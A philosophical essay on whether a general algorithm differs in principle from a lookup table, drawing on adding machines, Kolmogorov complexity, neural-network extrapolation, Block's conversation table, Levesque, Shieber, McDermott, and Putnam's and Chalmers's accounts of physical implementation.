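# Is the distinction between a general algorithm and a lookup table principled?

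## What separates an algorithm from a lookup table

A lookup table, such as a printed list of postage rates, stores an identifiable entry for each input, and a system reads the output from that entry. A general algorithm, such as long division, is a fixed, finite procedure that gives the right output for every input in a domain much larger than the procedure itself. The domain is the set of inputs that a function covers or that a system is judged on. Philosophers of mind have used the contrast to ask whether a machine that converses well must understand anything, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to ask whether a trained system has learned a method or memorised its examples. People dispute whether the difference is real, because a table and an algorithm can give exactly the same answers on a finite domain, and because a table can be compressed until it looks much like a procedure.

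### One function, two machines

A mathematical function specifies only which output belongs to each input. Addition maps (3, 4) to 7 whether or not anybody works out the sum. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to distinguish a function from the method of computing it. The register computes addition, whose properties (order makes no difference, adding zero changes nothing) are the same in Roman and Arabic numerals. To do this, it needs a way of writing the numbers and a series of steps from input to output. Most functions can be computed by several such procedures.

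A function that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible inputs. One machine, the table machine, stores all 10,000 sums. When somebody enters 58 and 67, it looks up the entry for that pair and prints 125. No sum exceeds 198, so each fits in eight bits, and the whole table takes 80,000 bits, or about ten kilobytes.

Another machine, the carrying machine, adds the way schoolchildren do on paper. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Then it writes the last carry in front to get 125. The University of Waterloo's *Integer addition*, a teaching page, sets out these steps for whole numbers of any length, and none of the steps depends on the numbers having two digits.

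Over the 10,000 pairs, the machines are extensionally equivalent, which means that they give the same output for every input, but they produce it differently. Harwood, in the online essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calls a program a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches the list for the right one. A compressed table is still a lookup table as long as some identifiable part of the program belongs to a particular pair, such as 58 and 67. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, point out that a long enough series of if-then statements is a table too. The carrying machine has no part that belongs to a particular pair. It uses its rule for carrying from the units column to the tens column in 4,500 of the 10,000 sums. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, attributes the whole difference to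 this kind of reuse, because a table uses separate storage for each output, while an algorithm stores a rule once and applies it throughout.

Whether a machine counts as using an algorithm or a lookup table can depend on how finely one describes it. Adding the two digits in a column is a single step of column addition, and the procedure leaves open how to do it. A child adding 8 and 7 may count up from 8 or may remember that the sum is 15, in which case the algorithm contains a small table. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, discusses a similar case, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version of the method finds remainders by repeated subtraction, while another leaves open how to find them. Every program that follows the detailed version also follows the looser one, but not vice versa. Seiller concludes that one program implements many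 algorithms at once. If so, we can't fully answer whether something is a table or an algorithm until we specify whether we are describing single steps, subroutines or the whole task.

### The sceptical argument

One reader of Harwood's essay saw no point in the distinction. For most practical purposes, the reader wrote, a program that computes a function is just "a very good compression algorithm" for the table of its answers.

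1. A physical system can tell apart only finitely many inputs, since its memory, its sensors and its working life all have limits.
2. For any function on a finite domain there is a finite table that holds the right output for every input.
3. So every such system is extensionally equivalent to some table, and no test of behaviour, not even an exhaustive one, separates them.
4. What remains is a difference inside, and that difference is one of length: the procedure packs the content of the table into less space.
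5. Packing comes in degrees.
6. "Algorithm" therefore names a well-compressed table, and no line divides the two.

Addition supports the point about degrees. The 10,000 stored sums can be cut to 5,050 by adding an instruction to put the smaller number first, since order makes no difference. Alternatively, the machine can store only the hundred one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and the ordering instruction reduces those sums to 55. Finally, it can store no sums at all and count upwards by ones. These changes lead in steps from a device that is plainly a lookup table to one that plainly is not.

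The sceptical claim about behaviour is correct, and Harwood concedes that not much of a distinction is left to care about when a table covers every possible input. But it is doubtful that the internal difference is only one of length. Each entry in the list of 5,050 belongs to one identifiable pair of numbers, while the entry for 8 + 7 in the list of one hundred is used in 199 different sums and belongs to none of them. The sceptical argument leaves out this difference in structure, although the difference is not perfectly sharp. Harwood's critics raised hybrids, such as a program that first reduces its input by a simple rule and then consults a table, and Harwood answered that such a program does "some degree" of computing the function. The distinction still holds, but as a spectrum with two clear ends and no sharp line between them.

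The argument also assumes that the domain is already fixed. Suppose somebody enters 134 and 58, which lie outside it. The sceptic can always offer a larger table, but that is a different table, which somebody has to build, whereas the carrying machine needs only room for another column. Harwood's main defence rests on this difference. A person does not contain a representation of every possible sensory input, and one could type far more sentences into a language model than it could store. In such cases, a table must fail on some inputs that the procedure handles correctly. The critic ended by saying that "which algorithm?" is nearly always a more useful question than "table or not?", and that almost all real programs mix tables and algorithms. Harwood accepted both points.

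### Measuring the length of a description

If compression carries so much of the argument, one would like to measure it. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a string of symbols *s* and a universal machine *U* (an idealised computer that can run any program), the definition is

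K_U(*s*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *s* },

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p*. The list of 10,000 sums in order has low complexity for its size, because a few lines of code will print it. A list of 80,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. No program can work out K for every string, although any compression software supplies an upper bound. The definition also takes no account of how long the shortest program runs, which other measures do count.

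The number depends on the language in which one writes the programs. A theorem limits the damage: for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant *c*, the same for every string, such that

|K_U(*s*) − K_U′(*s*)| ≤ *c*.

A program for U′ will run on U with a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length. If the string is billions of bits long and the translator is a million, the choice of language hardly matters.

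The choice of machine matters a great deal for small objects. In *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014) point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, that two machines can rank the same short strings in opposite orders, and that there is no objective default machine. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) reports that ordinary compression programs give a complexity above 40 to strings one or two symbols long. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.

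The addition table is small in this sense because, at ten kilobytes, it is shorter than the interpreter of any programming language in common use. A language could have a single symbol for a particular list of 80,000 coin tosses but need a program to describe the addition table. Such a language is contrived, but the theory has no definition of "contrived" that would exclude it. Whether an object of this size counts as "short enough to be an algorithm" therefore depends partly on the choice of language.

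### Size, coverage and extrapolation

The size criterion says that an algorithm is a description much shorter than the list of input-output pairs it reproduces. Carrying meets this criterion easily. Choi puts even the pencil-and-paper method for multiplication at about 800 bits, most of them for the one-digit products, and addition should need no more, while the list of sums takes 80,000 bits. (Harwood instead derives a minimum size for tables, so a program below that size cannot be a table.) Meeting the criterion is informative, since Seiller proves that the share of programs with a much shorter algorithm behind them falls to zero as programs grow. But "much shorter" has no number attached, and the constant *c* rules out a principled threshold for small objects. Choi therefore looks at growth. A system memorises if its description lengthens with the number of its outputs, and it "knows"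 a domain if its description stays fixed while its outputs multiply without limit. This makes the constant harmless, but it also changes how some adders are classified. A circuit that adds binary numbers needs more gates for longer numbers, so on Choi's definition it computes addition without knowing it, even if it agrees with the algorithm on every input it can accept. Choi presents this as a novel prediction. But a single circuit has one fixed size, and its classification now seems to depend on how an engineer would build a larger version.

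Counterfactual coverage is the range of untried inputs that a system would have answered correctly. Suppose someone tries 500 of the 10,000 sums and gets 500 right answers. A machine that stores only those 500 has no coverage, while the carrying machine would have got the other 9,500 right. The criterion also deals with lucky guesses. Šekrst and Skansi describe a program that answers any two one-digit numbers with a random number from 0 to 18, and they decline to call this computation, because the program has no procedure for addition. If all nineteen answers are equally likely, the program will get about five of the hundred sums right. Coverage cannot, however, separate the carrying machine from the complete table, which would also have answered all 9,500 correctly. Nobody can observe what a system would have done, so the evidence has to come from examining the mechanism or asking more questions,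 and each further question leaves fewer inputs untried.

Extrapolation comes from machine learning. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run examples (the training data) through the network, compare its outputs with the right answers, and repeatedly adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats, which comes to recognise cats it has not yet encountered. To check for this ability, developers keep some examples out of training and test the network on them afterwards, which is called a held-out test.

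With addition, researchers might train a network on 7,000 of the sums of pairs from 0 to 99 and hold out the other 3,000. A high score on the held-out sums would show that the network had done more than store the 7,000, but it would not show whether the network could add 134 and 58. The held-out sums all lie within the training support, the region of inputs that the training data could have contained, while 134 + 58 lies outside it and is therefore out of distribution. A glance at the weights would not settle whether the network had learned a general algorithm or a lookup table either. The weights contain no labelled rows, and Seiller argues that a bare list of them, though it specifies the computation completely, is not an informative algorithm.

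Under the proposed extrapolation criterion, an algorithm is what keeps working on inputs outside the training support. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a clear example, in which networks read ones and zeros one at a time and have to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Training used only short sequences and did not penalise failure on longer ones, yet some networks kept answering correctly however long the sequence became.

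Other successes have turned out to be less complete. In 2015 Kaiser and Sutskever presented the Neural GPU, a network that did binary arithmetic on random numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training. A year later, Price and colleagues found that it failed on long carries and on symmetric inputs, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) recounts. Adding 99,999 + 1, for example, requires a long carry because the 1 has to travel through every column. Random numbers seldom produce long carries, so even a test on very long random numbers can miss the fault. Success far from the training data is therefore evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, but it isn't proof, however far the test goes.

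### What the next input can reveal

This matters because two procedures that agree on past inputs can disagree on future ones. Any finite set of input-output pairs fits many functions, which give different outputs for other inputs. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used this in his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but evidence from perception experiments persuaded them that the brain does not use it and that their later algorithm for the same task was roughly right.

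The addition machines can also fail differently. Suppose three of them have answered all 10,000 sums correctly, and somebody enters 134 and 58. The carrying machine, given a third column, prints 192. The plain table has no such entry and prints an error message. The third machine, a variant of a design that one of Harwood's readers raised, is a table that drops any hundreds digit before looking up the answer, so it prints 92, the sum of 34 and 58.

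## A table of every possible conversation

The adding machines differed on 134 + 58 because the table did not include that sum. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a table that holds a sensible reply to anything a person could type in an hour-long conversation.

Block was attacking a view of intelligence based on a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first improved the idea by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. A machine that got through one conversation by luck would not qualify.

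### Block's machine

A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who go through them all and keep those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might model them on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

The machine stores the strings that survive. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. Block also describes a version that saves space by storing shared openings only once, as a tree with a branch for every remark the judge could make and one stored reply to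 each.

This machine satisfies the definition, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun for that exact point in that exact conversation. Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar point in 1956, writing that a definition of thinking for machines must involve "something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*).

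Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary kind, not because its replies came from programmers. He says in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers. He admits that he can't say what richer processing would consist of, beyond a guess that it involves general principles of learning and problem solving. He also doesn't think there need be only one kind, since Martians might be intelligent and process information differently from us. For his argument, he needs only one clear case of processing that is too poor to count as intelligent.

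The machine is useful here, even to somebody with no interest in defining intelligence, because it covers every possible conversation and is still a table. If the judge had typed something else, the machine would have given a sensible reply, whereas a recording would have played the same words regardless. It is a table because each reply belongs to one specific history of remarks and the machine never uses it anywhere else.

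### Replies from size

Block himself considers the obvious objection that nobody could build the table. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour of conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

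Conversation is an awkward example for this argument, since nobody knows what a rulebook for it would have to contain. Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), uses arithmetic instead. A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and looks up each sum in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on until the twentieth leads to the sum. Levesque considers it uncontroversial that this person isn't adding.

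Book A needs 10^200 entries. Levesque assumes the universe has 10^100 atoms (10^80 is a more usual estimate), and even then each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A partial copy would not help, because even if it held 10^20 sums, Levesque's limit on what anyone could store, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be one in 10^180.

Book B does the same job and is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of one-digit sums and four short procedures, which apply the carrying machine's method to twenty numbers at once. The reader only looks up pairs of digits, even to carry. To add 7 and 158, the reader looks up 7 and 8, finds 15 and keeps the 5. The reader then looks up the carried 1 and the 5, finds 06 and keeps the 6. Finally, the reader looks up the carried 0 and the 1 and finds 01, so the result is 165.

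Levesque claims that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they never find out that the symbols stand for numbers.

Levesque thinks Book B adds, but not because its table is small, since he says the same of two books with larger tables. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a table of a hundred rows and a hundred columns. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries in all, and consults it once for each number on the list. He counts these as addition in base 100 and base ten billion. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, he would not call a single lookup in the same device adding. The same 10^20 entries can therefore be part of an adding procedure or a substitute for one, depending on the steps around them.

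Levesque looks for a "general competence". Competence here means the procedure a system embodies, as opposed to its performance under limits of memory, time and noise. A page or so of changes would let Books B, C and D handle longer lists of longer numbers, while Book A can be extended only by adding entries. The figure of 10^200 shows that nobody can own Book A. The other books count as addition because of how they extend, which is a version of the extrapolation criterion.

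Levesque also wants the stronger conclusion that nobody could produce these sums without adding. Without a table, he argues, one has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and any such procedure that works for all lists deserves the name "addition", however bizarre it is. That is plausible for sums, though partly because he applies the name so broadly. He then infers that fluent Chinese would be even harder to fake. His target is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages from a rulebook without understanding them. This last step is an analogy, and Levesque himself says we can only wave our hands about the Chinese rulebook.

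How long a conversation could a physically possible table cover? Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates a limit. Suppose people talk at 200 words a minute and each word carries five bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. There are then roughly 2^(16.7*t*) different conversations lasting *t* seconds. If the store can hold *S* bits and each conversation costs only one of them, then

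2^(16.7*t*) ≤ *S*, so *t* ≤ log₂(*S*) / 16.7.

For *S*, Shieber allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across. That is far denser than any real device could be. A store the size of the universe could then hold a table covering 36.6 seconds of conversation. If signals also need time to cross the store, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, because a bigger store would respond too slowly. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a more realistic density, a store one mile in radius could cover 5.6 seconds.

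The result hardly depends on the details, because every additional second multiplies the required storage by about 100,000. A universe with ten times the radius could hold a table for a conversation only 0.6 seconds longer. At the same rate, Block's full hour would need around 10^18,000 entries, so his figure of 10^1500 was a large underestimate. McDermott uses a different method and also gets an exponent near 18,000. He limits the judge to remarks of 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and estimates about 10^367 possible remarks per turn. For fifty turns he gives a tree of about 10^17,500 nodes (his figures actually give closer to 10^18,400).

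### From possibility to growth

These numbers are so large because the table grows exponentially. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers have focused too much on whether a problem can be computed and too little on how the required resources grow with its size. Complexity theorists generally call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size *n*, such as *n*^2, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2^*n* does. Each additional number on Levesque's list multiplies the length of Book A by ten billion, but adds only one step per column for the person using Book B.

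One of Aaronson's examples has the same structure as Block's. No mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel asked about the narrower problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine can solve this by trying every possible string up to that length, though for *n* = 1,000 the search would outlast the stars. The limit makes the problem solvable in an uninformative way, and leaves the better question of whether some method finds short proofs in polynomial time. Limiting a conversation to an hour has the same effect. Block's table shows that an hour of sensible talk is computable, which was never really in doubt, but leaves open how much computation a machine would need to produce it.

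Growth is also a more robust measure than the length of a single description, because almost no choice of machine or encoding turns exponential growth into polynomial growth. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps would be faster than a polynomial one that takes *n*^10,000 steps at any realistic size, but Aaronson observes that such cases have seldom mattered in practice. However, the measure has the same limitation as Choi's definition of knowing, since a single table doesn't grow.

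Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the suggestion that intelligence be defined as sensible conversation produced without exponential growth. He replies that this definition concedes his main point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also finds it ambiguous. Some smaller variant of his table might qualify if the machine need only postpone the exponential growth for long enough. If the machine must avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may itself rely on methods that would become unworkable on longer problems. Aaronson says that complexity theory contributes insights to the debate about machine minds but does not "dissolve" it.

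### Could the table be an optimised mind?

McDermott accepts that the table is absurdly large but objects to Block's verdict on it. He first asks where the table would come from. Suppose actors write it by improvising Aunt Bertha's reply to everything. If one actor answered the judge live, the judge would be talking to the actor. A crowd of actors could instead stay one remark ahead, each preparing a reply to one thing the judge might type next. A larger crowd could stay two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree of possible conversations in advance. McDermott sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to actors and starts talking to a machine, so he disallows any table made this way.

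McDermott's alternative starts from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. He assumes that such a program is possible and that it has whatever mental states she has, except perhaps conscious experience. The program repeatedly reads a remark, reacts to it using a store of knowledge, and updates the store. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs into a more efficient form, then inserts a separate branch for each of the 10^367 possible remarks. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and replace all the reasoning with an instruction to print that reply. It does the same for the second remark, the third, and so on. Eventually only an enormous list of if-then statements is left, which McDermott proves is equivalent to Block's table.

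The program's behaviour during the hour is the same at every step, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which it would lose its mental states and stop being intelligent. He concludes that the possibility that the table is intelligent can't be dismissed out of hand.

The lack of a sharp step is weak evidence that nothing changed, since small steps also lead from the 10,000 stored sums to a machine that counts upwards by ones. In McDermott's own example, the program first stores the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place and consults it whenever the subject comes up. By the end, the store of knowledge is gone and "Herb" appears in a vast number of separate replies, so the compiler has removed the kind of reuse that makes something an algorithm.

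The compiler also raises a difficulty, because it works out each reply by carrying out the model's own operations on a known remark. If carrying out those operations amounts to thinking, the thinking seems to have happened during compilation, once for each possible conversation, and the table contains a record of it. The compiler then looks very much like the actors whom McDermott ruled out. It is hard to see how its transformations can be mindless, as he says they are, if the program they carry out is not.

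I find another of his observations, about the tree, more damaging to a quick reading of Block. Any computer that runs for a fixed time passes through finitely many states, and if it never returns to an earlier state, a diagram of everything it might do is a tree like Block's. A program that reasons its way to each reply has such a diagram too. So to tell whether a system is a lookup table, one has to know how it gets from one state to the next, which the tree alone doesn't show.

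### Whether impossibility is an answer

Block responds to all the arguments from size that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking an account of what intelligence is, and an example can refute a definition even if nobody could ever build it. He adds, less seriously, that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head. Levesque finds this kind of possibility "vacuous" and puts Book A in the same class as perpetual motion machines. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Block's example would matter only if Turing had been defining thought, and that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the test in the actual world thinks.

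These positions conflict less than they seem to. Block is right about definitions, and the one he attacked fails even if there are too few atoms to build his table. But most people who test a machine want to know what sort of machine it is, and for them the table's size is a very good answer to his objection. By Shieber's figures, an unrestricted conversation of one minute is enough to rule out a table with an entry for every conversation. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (julianrdcosta, 2026) uses the argument from size against Erik Hoel's case that language models are not conscious.

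The bound implies that a real machine which converses for an hour must use the same parts in many different conversations, but not that those parts are impressive. Block suggests a hybrid of a few small trees and a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. He thinks such a machine might converse about as well as most people, since people get bored and lose the thread. McDermott replies that such tricks don't significantly reduce the figure of 10^17,500, and that the chatbots of his day, which relied on them, were very easy to expose. His reply rules out those chatbots, but many other designs could fall between a bag of tricks and a model of Aunt Bertha.

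### Ruling out a table by counting bits

Shieber's argument can be applied to a program small enough to send by email, provided one knows its length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) derives the smallest size that a table could have. Suppose the table has *m* cells, counting inputs and outputs together, and the program may replace each string with a codeword to save space. String *i* appears *r_i* times and has a codeword of *l_i* bits. For the program to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, the lengths have to satisfy a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

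Σ 2^(−*l_i*) ≤ 1.

Short codewords use up this allowance quickly, so making some strings shorter forces others to be longer. The total length, Σ *r_i l_i*, is smallest when *l_i* = log₂(*m* / *r_i*), with the shortest codewords going to the commonest strings. If somebody has tested *n* input-output pairs and all the strings are different, then *m* = 2*n*, every *r_i* is 1, and the table takes at least

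2*n* log₂(2*n*) bits.

For 501 pairs, the formula gives about 9,989 bits, which would just fit in a 10,000-bit program. For 502 pairs it gives about 10,011, so a 10,000-bit program that answers 502 such pairs correctly cannot be storing them one by one. The real threshold is lower, because the formula leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes the entries. Harwood advises testers to choose inputs with varied outputs, since repeated outputs take few bits to store.

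The proof is sound for tables that store both inputs and outputs, but many tables store only the outputs. The table of sums from 0 to 99 took 80,000 bits because it held just the outputs, in order, and each entry's position identified its pair of inputs. Harwood's formula gives a minimum of more than 220,000 bits for the same sums, so a program can be well below the bound and still be a lookup table. A commenter on the essay raised a general form of this problem, which is that a program can use a hash function to turn any input into a row number and so doesn't need to store the inputs.

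The commenter proposed counting distinct outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this number limits a program with a table anywhere inside it. For the 10,000-bit program, one would then need about a thousand different outputs, because 502 would take up only 4,500 bits. For addition, the count gives a much weaker limit, because there are only 199 different sums. If a hash function sent all pairs with the same sum, such as 58 + 67 and 60 + 65, to the same row, the table would need just 199 entries, but the hash function would already have done the addition.

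Mixed programs raise the same issue. Harwood gives the example of a program that finds the last digit of a whole number and then looks up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. He counts this as computing the function because the program has a fixed length and is right for every input. Levesque would presumably agree, since he accepted Book C. Another commenter described a program that can check an answer but can only find one by trying every possible answer in turn. It contains no table of answers, but most people would not call this knowing how to solve the problem.

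Harwood notes that ruling out a table also doesn't show which function the program computes. The 502 correct answers would show that the program uses some regularity in the pairs, but not that the regularity holds for the 503rd.

Harwood wants the distinction for prediction, so his concession about tables that cover every possible input applies to Block's machine, which is where Block thinks the difference matters most. Harwood is right about predicting the next reply within the hour, because looking inside the machine would not change the forecast, but this no longer holds in the sixty-first minute. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. An imagined critic replies that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died. Block "cheerfully" agrees that people probably have a capacity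 in this sense that his machine lacks. He adds that describing this capacity requires talking about the mechanisms inside and saying which of them would keep working if the others had no limits.

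## Rocks, recordings and what a system would have done

Block's concession about people who never tire or die is a claim about something nobody will ever observe. Hilary Putnam's argument about ordinary objects shows why an account of computation needs such claims. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam set out to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. If Putnam is right, a rock carries out every procedure of this kind, and it is pointless to ask whether it uses an algorithm or a table.

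### Putnam's rock

Putnam's example is an automaton that takes no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof. Suppose somebody watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice. Let *s*₁ cover every condition it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ every condition in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. Then define

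*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇,

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆,

and let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The method works for any other automaton without inputs, because the rock always supplies a fresh condition to stand for the next state.

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to move from *a* to *b*. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither group. An automaton may also have rules that a particular run never uses, such as one leading from state C to state D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam has matched only a trace, the series of states the automaton goes through on one run. For a real implementation, Chalmers requires that if the system were in a state standing for C, it would move to one standing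 for D, however it had got there. He doesn't rely on many people's first complaint, that *a* and *b* are unnatural groupings, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

### Replaying one sum

Suppose somebody films the carrying machine while it adds 58 and 67, then plays the film on a screen. The film shows every step, down to the final 125. It improves on the rock in one respect, since each frame reliably leads to the next whatever the weather. But there is only one series of frames. If a viewer asks for 21 + 34, the screen still shows 125, which is the right answer for only 74 of the 10,000 possible pairs.

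Chalmers says much the same of "a videotape of my life", which might go through the same series of states as he does without being a cognitive system. He argues that cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way. On this view, counterfactual coverage is part of what it is to add, as well as evidence that a machine adds, so a machine that would have failed on nearly every other pair was not adding.

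Not everyone accepts that events that never happen can matter in this way. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. Chalmers can grant something close to this, so the dispute is about whether a trace is enough. In a note, Chalmers mentions a related worry that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. Maudlin thought that blocking an idle connection could not by itself change or remove a system's conscious experience, and argued from this that cognition is not based in computation. Chalmers leaves that argument for another occasion.

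The worry has less force when the question is what a machine computes. Suppose somebody cuts the wire that carries from the units column to the tens column, then enters 21 and 34. This sum needs no carry, so the machine goes through the same steps as before and prints 55. But if the next pair is 58 and 67, it prints 115 instead of 125. The machine is now wrong on 4,500 of its 10,000 sums, and anyone predicting its answers needs to know about the wire.

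### Cheap ways to pass

Chalmers uses counterfactuals to defeat Putnam's proof, then shows that they are surprisingly easy to satisfy. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that runs through a fixed series of states regardless of its surroundings, and the dial is a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. The object's state is [*i*, *j*] when the clock is at *i* and the dial is at *j*.

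With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on stand for the automaton's actual run. If the run never reaches C, then [1, 2] can stand for C, [2, 2] for whatever follows C, and so on. Further dial settings cover any remaining states. The clock needs an endless series of states so that every state has a successor. The object then satisfies every rule of the automaton, including those the actual run never uses, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor.

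An automaton that takes inputs has branches, because its next state depends on which input it receives. The clock-and-dial trick fails here because the clock advances in the same way whatever the input. Putnam made a more limited claim about such automata, that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If this is true, functionalism (the view that having a mind is a matter of internal organisation) would collapse into behaviourism (the view that only dispositions to behave matter).

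Chalmers finds that this claim also fails as stated but needs only a small repair. Two different histories of inputs may leave an object in the same physical condition, which would then have to stand for two different states of the automaton. An object that keeps a list of all its inputs avoids this, because each history leaves a different list. Each list can then stand for the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. A dial again supplies any states that no history reaches.

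Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Oddly, if the first machine also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, it satisfies the definition of an implementation of the prime tester. Whoever draws up the mapping has to do the prime testing, by calculating what the prime tester would do after each history, because the list only records the inputs.

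A similar trick works for addition. A jukebox could hold 10,000 films of the carrying machine, one for each pair of numbers. When given 58 and 67, it plays the film of that sum, and every frame leads reliably to the next. A few extra films that begin partway through a sum could cover any states that ordinary sums never reach. If the machine accepts numbers only at the start, the jukebox satisfies all the conditionals so far. It covers every pair of numbers and displays the intermediate steps, but it is still a lookup table with films as its entries.

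Coverage therefore separates computing from replaying one run, but a complete table still meets the requirement. Chalmers recognises this problem and mentions Block's machine. He is unsure whether a finite table would qualify, because it runs out of replies at its limit, though he asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off.

Automata of this kind can't settle the matter for another reason. By a standard theorem, any two of them with the same input-output behaviour implement the same simpler automaton, which also has that behaviour. So one simplest description fits both a carrying machine and a complete table, even if they work quite differently inside.

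### States with separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is to give the states parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], and each part has a rule for its next value:

*S*′ʲ = *f*ⱼ(*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ; *I*),

where *I* is the input. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of values, so changing one region while leaving the others alone has to produce the effects that the rules require.

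For the carrying machine, the parts include the digits still to add, the digits of the answer so far, and the carry. If somebody pauses it after the units column of 58 + 67 and changes the carried 1 to 0, it resumes by adding 5 and 6 without the carry and prints 115 instead of 125. Somebody could also set the machine to a combination that no sum produces. A 9 in the units column of the answer never occurs with a carried 1, because 9 + 9 is only 18, but the machine would still add the 1 to the tens if it were set that way.

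The jukebox fails this test. If someone paints out the carried 1 on one frame, the next frame still shows 12 and the answer is still 125. The jukebox may have another film that begins with 5, 6 and no carry, but playing it requires changing films, which is different from changing one part of a state.

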